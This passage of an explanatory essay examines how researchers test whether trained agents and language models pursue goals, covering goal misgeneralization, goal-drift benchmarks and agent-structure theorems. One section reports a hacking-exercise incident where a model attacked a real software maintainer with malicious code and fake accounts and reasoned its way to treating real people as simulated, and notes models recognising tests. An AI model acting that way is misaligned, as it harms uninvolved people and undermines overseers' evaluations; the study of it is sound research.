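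Convergence doesn't even show that the end state is good. Blayney and colleagues also tested untrained looped models with random weights. With input injection, most of the designs already settled at fixed points. As *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* puts it, motion "under-determines the computation".

Every network that steadily approaches a fixed point descends a loss in a weak sense, because its distance from that point keeps falling. The claim becomes informative when researchers choose the loss independently, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did. Their loss compares the network's answer with the correct label, which the network doesn't receive when it classifies a new image. It therefore can't compute the loss or its slope, but training has shaped its layers so that their corrections usually point in a direction that lowers the loss. Similarly,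 each entry in controller B's table moves the marker closer to the centre, though B never computes a distance.

The refinement experiments didn't test whether the network compares candidates. Even if the successive states count as candidates, the network always computes its answer from the last one instead of scoring them and keeping the best.

In the final readout, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and an image classifier scores every label. But Hubinger and colleagues don't generally count image classifiers as optimizers, so in their view scoring the possible outputs can't be enough to make a system an optimizer.

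Still, nothing about a forward pass rules out a comparison. Many networks use the operation $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and with it a network can pick the larger of two scores:

$$\max(a,b) = b + \max(0,\, a-b)$$

Two rounds of pairwise comparison pick the best of four scores. A network could therefore predict the results of four moves in parallel, score them and choose the best in one pass. TreeQN does a more elaborate version of this with its built-in tree search. These examples don't show whether training produces such a mechanism in a network without a built-in search.

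### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) showed how a single forward pass could do this by running gradient descent on the examples. The correct answers are part of the input, so the network has what it needs to compute a loss.

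Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the number that goes with 3. Fitting the rule $y = wx$ means finding the $w$ that minimizes

$$L(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

From $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives $w = 0.1 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 1$, so the prediction for 3 is 3. For any query $x_q$ and step size $\eta$, the prediction after this first step is

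$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i x_q).$$

This is a weighted sum of the example answers. In its simplest, linear form, *attention*, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different tokens, computes such a sum. One layer can therefore carry out one step, and the next can repeat it on the part of each answer that remains unexplained. The predictions go from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, and the error halves with every layer.

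Von Oswald and colleagues first constructed suitable weights by hand, then trained small transformers with linear attention on problems of this type. The trained networks' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent or, with more layers, a modified version of it. The same group later called such behaviour mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues' usage partly supports this, since they count training algorithms as optimizers. But the layer in this example computes neither $L$ nor a list of candidate values for $w$. It is equally accurate to describe the same formula as a vote in which each example's weight depends on how its input relates to the query.

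Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that the result does not carry over to real language models. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples ignores their order, for instance, while a language model's answer may depend on it. Fu and colleagues (2023) studied linear problems like the one above and found that trained transformers improve from layer to layer more like Newton's method than like gradient descent. Newton's method also uses the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps. A forward pass may still run an iterative algorithm, but their result suggests that the algorithm is not gradient descent.

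Such an algorithm may also work only on prompts similar to those in training. If the weights in the example fix the step size at 0.1, adding a third correct pair, (4, 8), makes the first prediction 12.6 instead of the correct 6. The error then grows by 10 per cent with each further layer. The network still takes gradient steps, but they are too large for the new prompt.

### What fixed depth limits

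An ordinary forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute when each step needs the result of the one before.

A network could plan a route on the five-by-five grid by marking the goal, then having each layer mark every cell next to one already marked. Eight layers are enough for any start and goal on the open grid, since opposite corners are eight moves apart. But walls can turn the grid into a single winding corridor that takes 24 moves from end to end. Eight layers would cover only a third of that corridor, whereas controller A searches for longer.

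A wider network can get around this. It could record whether a route connects each of the 625 ordered pairs of cells, instead of just marking 25 cells. Each layer could then join pairs of known routes into routes up to twice as long, so five layers would cover routes of up to 32 moves. So fixed depth rules out particular methods more clearly than it rules out tasks.

Theorists have struggled to prove what such networks cannot do. Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) explains that theorists often model neural networks as circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. If the circuits can differ arbitrarily from one input size to the next, researchers could not prove that these circuits fail on even one problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems thought to need exponentially long computations. One reader objected that larger models usually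 have more layers, so constant depth is only a rough description.

Trained models may also fail to use the depth they have. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models relied more on their later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that needed more steps of reasoning. But small transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so the transformer design allows this.

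Looped models can adjust their depth to the input. Logan stopped processing each token once its prediction had settled, and matched the quality of eight repetitions with an average of 4.94. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a model that refines its state until another repetition would barely change it. Both methods can stop at a wrong answer, though some evidence suggests that settling and accuracy go together. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) found that networks that reached the same end state from different starts did better on problems harder than those in training.

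### One pass, a whole text or an agent at work

Each token a language model writes becomes input to its later passes. If a model with 80 layers writes 500 tokens, its last token can depend on a chain of up to about 40,000 layers. Csordás and colleagues therefore describe written reasoning as a form of recurrence in which words carry results from one step to the next. A model that cannot plan the 24-move corridor in one pass could write down the route cell by cell and cross out dead ends.

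A language model could write three plans, criticize each and choose one, so many forward passes can together carry out a search even if each pass is simple, like a shallow circuit. The objective of that search might be a sentence in the prompt, which is part of the system only if we define the system to include the text as well as the model.

Recovery also works differently over a whole text. A small disturbance inside a pass may leave the chosen token unchanged, although later passes may still read the disturbed internal states. If the token does change, the rest of the text may take another course. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of deterministic chaos in language models, in which small differences can grow into large ones. But two very different texts may still reach the same answer, just as Flint's tree reaches its full size with different branches. One could test for this kind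 of recovery by inserting a mistake into the model's reasoning and checking whether the final answer is still correct, even if the wording differs.

With an agent, the system also includes the surroundings that the network acts on. A single lookup in B's table doesn't converge on anything, but B and its tray together bring the marker to the centre from every cell. Likewise, suppose an engineer connects Flint's face recognizer to a motor that turns a camera towards any face the network detects. The face moves to the middle of the picture from many starting positions, and returns there after somebody knocks the camera. The network and the camera together are an optimizing system, even if the network alone is not. Adding the motor doesn't change the verdict under the search-based definition, because it doesn't make the network compare candidates.

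An agent may also search outside its network, for instance when the program around a language model uses a reward model to pick the best of many answers. The agent would still be searching if the language model were replaced by a lookup table that returned stored replies at random.

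## Testing whether trained agents pursue an outcome

Controllers A and B aim for the centre of the grid because somebody built them to. A trained agent learns its target, which may be the outcome that training rewarded or something that always accompanied that outcome, such as the red colour of the doors in the training mazes.

A *perturbation test* tries to separate a candidate target from whatever usually appears with it. The experimenter changes the situation so that they no longer appear together, then observes which the agent still reaches. If the agent learned to reach a red door in a maze, for example, the experimenter could put a blue door in one corner and a red vase in another. If the agent keeps walking to the vase, doors are not its target. If it keeps walking to the door, red things are not its target, though tall rectangles might be.

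### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers published a general version of this procedure in 1973, as part of *perceptual control theory*, which holds that people and animals act to keep what they perceive at preferred values. His *test for the controlled variable* goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable the system keeps at some value.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing about it.
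3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. If it moves as far as predicted, drop the guess and try another.
5. If it moves much less, find out what cancelled the disturbance, and check that the system's own action did it.
6. Check that the system can sense the variable. Blocking the sensor should end the resistance.
7. Try other disturbances, especially ones that separate this variable from similar ones.

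Suppose we guess that a thermostat set to 20 °C controls the temperature of the room. We open a window, which would cool an unheated room to 12 °C, but the boiler runs for longer and the room stays near 20 °C. If we disconnect the sensor, the correction stops. Both results fit the guess. Then we reconnect the sensor and put a small lamp next to it that warms it by 3 °C. The room settles at 17 °C, while the sensor stays at 20 °C. So the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, which matches the room's temperature only when nothing else heats or cools the sensor.

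This test is stricter than Flint's definition because it depends on the system's sensors and actions, not only on outcomes. For example, a ball in a bowl resists every push, but it fails the sixth step because nothing senses where it is.

The test requires a disturbance because a well-controlled variable hardly changes and gives someone who only watches little evidence. According to an article in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the theory predicts that good control leaves no reliable statistical relationship between what a person senses and what they do.

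A demonstration in Mindreadings' *Just Following Instructions* asks people to control the size of a disk that appears among other disks. While the other disks stay the same, people seem to follow the instruction. Changing the other disks reveals that people were controlling the relationship between the sizes. Instructors therefore can't assume that people control what they are told to control. Similarly, an agent rewarded for an outcome may be pursuing something else.

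### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments designed to show this in trained neural networks. The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places.

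The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Since an agent can also bump into a coin by accident, they compared this agent with one that could not see coins. The agent that could see them missed the coin slightly less often, so perhaps it was not completely indifferent to coins.

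"Move right" and "move to the wall" both explain this behaviour. To test which explanation was correct, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The training method produces an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An agent that chose moves by comparing these estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, so the critic's estimates, the most obvious candidate for a stored objective, did not guide the agent's moves.

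Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level, and those agents learned to reach coins anywhere. In mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a larger region during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

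Another maze resembles the red-doors example. The agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, so colour mattered more to its choice than shape.

In the remaining experiment, an agent collected keys to open chests, using one key per chest, and only opening chests gave a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

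The numbers of keys and chests affect how much a test like this reveals about an agent's target. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent that values keys for their own sake would do noticeably worse at collecting chests. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests qualify, because such an agent makes long detours. With 3 keys and 10 chests, it picks up keys a little too eagerly but still opens about as many chests as it should, so even a thousand of these levels would provide very little evidence about its target.

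### Editing the target inside a network

Experimenters can also disturb the agent instead of its surroundings. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking networks, which had 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

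The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places split at some square. The network reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. A simple statistical model using only three distances from each maze predicted the network's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when this distance was short, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. A program that planned routes to the cheese would not need the straight-line distance once it had the walking distance, so this is some evidence against a clean route search.

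About halfway through the network, its state consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers found by eye that eleven channels tracked the cheese's location. To check this, they replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

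The researchers then set a single number in one channel to +5.5. The network often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited number's position in the grid instead of to the real cheese. The control was only partial because some places were hard to target and the network sometimes didn't go to the target, just as it sometimes didn't go to the cheese. For each target square, the researchers also measured the average probability that the network gave to each correct move along the way. In small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

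In Flint's terms, a microscopic change retargets this network at least some of the time. That makes it more like controller A, which stores the position of its goal, than like controller B, which uses a table. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses an internal record of where the cheese is. But it doesn't show that the network searches, because editing controller E's stored goal would redirect it perfectly even though E doesn't search.

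### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The coin and key experiments end in a description such as "moves right". MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. An agent is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it wants that thing helps to predict its choices. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is

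$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $U$ is the utility function we suspect it of pursuing, $D$ runs over its decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information it has at each decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. For each achievable level of expected utility, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the most random policy that achieves it. Each of these policies is a model of the agent that assumes only the goal and a level of skill. The score is how much better, on average, the most accurate of these models predicts the agent's choices than a random guess does.

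In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also picks the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average log-probability is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50,$$

while a blind guess gets $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse therefore scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

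We can apply MEG to controller A by assuming that utility is 1 if the marker reaches the centre in the fewest possible moves and 0 otherwise. There are six shortest routes from a corner, and the best model gives each a probability of 1/6. Choosing moves at random gives each a probability of 1/256. A's run therefore scores $\log_2(256/6)$, or 5.42 bits, the same as its score on Yudkowsky's measure with the random-step baseline. B makes the same choices, so it gets the same score.

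To use the measure, an experimenter must choose the variables that the goal is about. If these include the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because it perfectly pursues the goal of acting as it does. If they leave out what the agent pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. The experimenter must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, since a record of the agent's behaviour isn't enough.

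MEG is also measured over a particular range of situations. It could hardly separate "reach the coin" from "reach the end" if it were computed on the original coin levels. Separating them requires moving the coin before computing MEG, so MEG doesn't replace the perturbation test.

A narrower goal can fit an agent's behaviour better than its true goal. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues lengthened the goal region from one square to four and computed the best policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell as the task became easier, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent is trying to do it. But the best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it still scored highly for the goal of reaching only those squares. They also proved that if an agent can affect a target only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that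 step as for the target. For example, an agent that can affect next week's result only through tomorrow's will score at least as high for tomorrow's result.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their cases is a mouse in a grid without cheese, where looking for cheese and wandering at random are indistinguishable. MEG gives 0 whenever the agent can't affect the utility, which seems right, so this case is not much of a problem. Their point about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want any cheese, this piece of cheese or an end to its hunger. Testing each distinction requires its own disturbance, and the list of distinctions has no natural end. This limits how precisely an experimenter can identify a target, but a test can still rule out a wrong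 one, as the test with the permeable wall did.

They are also sceptical about inspecting a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program could not determine from the weights which task a network had learned. Mini and colleagues had more success with a network's activations, perhaps because they knew what they were looking for and could check it by moving the cheese.

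### Skill, willingness and drift in language models

An agent may miss a target because it is pursuing something else or because it is unable to reach the target. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to distinguish these cases by defining goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities. They first measure those abilities separately, then estimate how well the model would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare that estimate with its actual performance.

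For example, suppose a model adds up a column of figures correctly nine times in ten, and a larger task requires three such sums. If it used its ability fully, it would get all three right about 73 per cent of the time. If it manages only 40 per cent, poor arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

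This improves on counting successes, but combining several abilities over a long task may itself be an ability, and a model that lacks it would look as if it weren't pursuing the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests basic skills first and then changes the environment. To address the same difficulty, it also checks whether the model's activations contain information about the goal.

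Other researchers test whether a model keeps to its goal under pressure. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a language model manages a simulated stock portfolio. Its instructions give it one goal, such as keeping carbon emissions low. Over 30 simulated quarters, it receives news of competitors' profits and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which directly tells it to change its goal. The *goal drift* score measures how much less of its budget the model puts into suitable stocks than it does in a run without pressure. If the proportion is 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

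The four models tested, all from 2024, each drifted from their goal. With plain instructions, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

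Some of the drift under plain instructions may be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request, since a real fund manager would also listen to stakeholders. The models also became more prone to repeating patterns in the text as it grew longer, and this tendency correlated with drift. A model may therefore buy oil shares because it bought them last quarter, without having changed its goal.

The scoring matters too. Arike and colleagues add up investments over the whole period, so an agent that strays from its goal for the first 10 of 30 equal quarters and then returns completely still ends with a score of about 0.33. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) scores the agent's current state, so an agent that returns to its goal also returns to a score of zero. The second method is better for testing whether an agent is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because his definition requires recovery.

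### Replaying a security incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning it called its targets "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

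The model may have been trying to finish the exercise by whatever means worked, or it may have been trying to finish within the rules but with a false belief about who was real. Controller F, with its miswired wheels, raised the same question of whether the goal or the model of the world was at fault. Correcting the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes would distinguish the two explanations.

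Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this at the Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers wrote a summary of this kind covering the history up to just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a program without internet access invented the results of its actions. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

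With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

So a simple mistake about the facts doesn't explain the attacks. The goal "finish by any means that nobody has expressly forbidden" fits better, since the explicit ban usually worked. But the experiment can change what the summary contains without controlling what the model concludes from it. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the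 conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as a kind of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task. If they are right, the model's beliefs partly depend on its goal, and nobody can vary one while holding the other constant.

The researchers also ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

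| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

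Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, and a version of GPT-5.5 with better hacking skills might too. Only the models' written reasoning distinguishes the two zeros, and such reasoning isn't always a faithful account of why a model acts.

The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret for another reason. These models considered that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real people, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

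### What a passed test leaves open

Every experiment uses finitely many disturbances. If a system fails in a share $p$ of situations, it passes $n$ randomly chosen tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent that stopped at the permeable wall 2.6 per cent of the time would have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through on all 114 runs. By the same calculation, a controller that passed 10,000 random wall layouts on the five-by-five grid could still fail on about 330 million of the 1.1 trillion possible ones. The calculation also assumes that future situations resemble the tests. An opponent can search for situations in which the system fails and make them common, as the attacks on KataGo did.

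A test also does not rule out explanations that nobody thought of. The coin agent's behaviour fits both "move right" and "move away from the start". Levels in which the agent starts in the middle would distinguish these two explanations, but not some other pairs.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the goals "avoid harming people" and "avoid harming people when somebody may be checking" predict the same behaviour. Changing the scenario can distinguish between them only if the model mistakes the new test for ordinary use.

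These tests all measure outcomes, so they provide only indirect evidence about search. On the open grid, B and E pass every test that A passes, although A is the only one of the three that searches. F also searches, but it fails. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Inferring a mechanism from behaviour requires a further premise about which mechanisms could have produced that behaviour, such as a limit on memory or a theorem that links success across many tasks to some internal structure.

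## Whether robust goal pursuit requires internal search

Since 2019, a few researchers have looked for a theorem that would let them infer a system's internal mechanism from its behaviour. *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, covers the question of whether anything that acts like an agent must also be built like one, which would usually mean containing a search procedure.

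In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. Garrabrant left both terms undefined, and the challenge was to find definitions that make the implication both true and informative. If agent-like behaviour is defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the implication is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Garrabrant suggested that the architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

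Garrabrant also allowed this architecture to lie in a system's history instead of in the system itself, because somebody might have used the architecture to fill in a huge lookup table. One commenter applied this to the wasp *Sphex*, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. We could say that the wasp is not an agent, or that it is part of a larger agent, evolution, which tried out responses on the wasp's ancestors. The second answer saves the implication but leaves open whether anything inside the wasp searches.

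In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) conjectures that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as systems get larger or optimize more strongly. The search process has to be a separate part that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and exchanges almost no other information with the rest of the system. Because the conjecture is about the system itself, Wentworth does not accept a proof that a system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts.

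Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, adds a representation of the agent's values as a third part and treats agent structure as a matter of degree. One result Altair hopes for is a formula that calculates the least agent structure a trained model could have from its size, running time and performance. Altair would be equally excited by a disproof.

### Why passing tests cannot exclude a table

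Any finite series of tests produces finitely many sequences of observations. A lookup table could store the action that any successful policy takes after each sequence. Even excellent performance therefore can't, by itself, rule out that a system is using such a table.

Because such tables grow exponentially with the number of steps, as Block's did with the length of the conversation, Altair proposes considering only policies whose description is shorter than some limit. If a short policy does as well as the table, it must rely on some regularity that allows the table's contents to be compressed. No policy would perform well if the limit were too strict, so Altair suggests setting it no lower than the description length of an actual agent.

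A limit on program length excludes large tables, but it doesn't favour search over other short programs. On the open grid, controller E's four rules are at least as short as controller A's search. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where always following the left-hand wall leads to the exit. The tests must therefore include environments so diverse that no such simple trick works in all of them. Altair doesn't specify which environments would be enough.

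The other way to exclude lookup tables is to add environments until some have no entry in the table. A policy with agent structure might still do well in those environments, since it can work out responses to situations nobody prepared it for.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal how its environment works. Here a *world model* is a set of estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.

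They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. Every state must be reachable from every other through some sequence of actions. They also assume that the agent always sees the current state and never chooses its actions at random.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent must satisfy a *regret bound*,

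$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P_{\max},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the best chance of success that any policy could achieve. For example, if $P_{\max}$ is 60 per cent and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible outcomes, and its choice indicates which one is more likely. Suppose the tray under the grid is slippery, so pushing the marker right from a certain cell works only 70 per cent of the time. The agent has to make ten such pushes, returning the marker to the cell after each one. With its first action, it commits either to at most $r$ successes or to more than $r$. It can't affect how the pushes turn out, so it should commit to the more likely outcome.

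| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | at most 8 |

The best agent first chooses "at most" when $r$ is 7. An observer can work out from this switch alone that a push succeeds with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about 0.01 wide. The observer learns less from a less reliable agent. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent may choose either outcome when $r$ is 6 or 7, so the switch could come anywhere from 6 to 8.

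The theorem gives a general limit on the error. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat p$ is the observer's estimate of it, then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.7. An agent with a $\delta$ of 0.1 that handles goals of depth $n = 101$ gives an error of at most 0.068, and one with a $\delta$ of 0.5 that handles goals of depth 1,001 gives an error of at most 0.029. An agent can therefore fail often and still reveal an accurate model, if its goals are deep enough. For rare events, however, the error can be large relative to the probability. If the true probability is 0.001, the first agent's error could be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

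The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to lead to a particular cell without knowing how often that action works. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can determine the transition probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's policy.

They also tried a simplified version of their procedure on trained agents, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the regret bound. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

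### Information without search

The theorem holds for every policy that satisfies the regret bound, and a large enough table can satisfy it. For the ten pushes, a table needs only eleven entries for the first action: "more than" for $r$ from 0 to 6, and "at most" for $r$ from 7 to 10. A fixed rule can then bring the marker back after each push. These entries encode the probability of a successful push, so an observer can recover it, but the table never compares plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

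The theorem is still an advance on the *good regulator theorem* of Conant and Ashby (1970), which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's policy is deterministic. Such a policy could give the same action in every state, so calling it a model means very little. The newer theorem shows that a general agent's policy contains enough information to predict what any action will do, within the stated error. The agent must therefore acquire this information in training, even if no part of its program looks like a model.

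*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two outcomes and always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also found simpler goals from which an observer can recover the model. The agent chooses between $r$ successes in a row and $k$ failures in a row, which have probabilities $p^r$ and $(1-p)^k$, instead of counting successes. If it prefers one success to four failures in a row, but three failures in a row to one success, then $p$ must lie between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than the original bound's $1/\sqrt{n}$.

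The extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe shows most clearly that the theorem doesn't require planning. The theorem holds even if the agent sees nothing, because the goals concern the actual states and the agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. The goals also have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can move entirely at random and will eventually return to the right cell as often as necessary. Cifuentes notes that the only "reasoning" comes at the first step, when the agent decides which outcome is likelier. The result might not hold if slow successes counted for less. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing the probabilities.

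### What an agent has to remember

Other theorems concern an agent's memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that must succeed in several environments and work out which one they are in. Suppose one tray has properly connected wheels, and another has controller F's wheels, which rotate every command a quarter turn clockwise. In the cell above the centre, the agent must command "down" on the first tray but "right" on the second. The marker's position is the same on both trays, so the agent must remember something from its earlier moves to choose the correct command.

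Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both environments, what it remembers must differ between them when it reaches such a cell. They measure the difference by the *total variation distance* (TV), which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that never overlap:

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\Delta}$$

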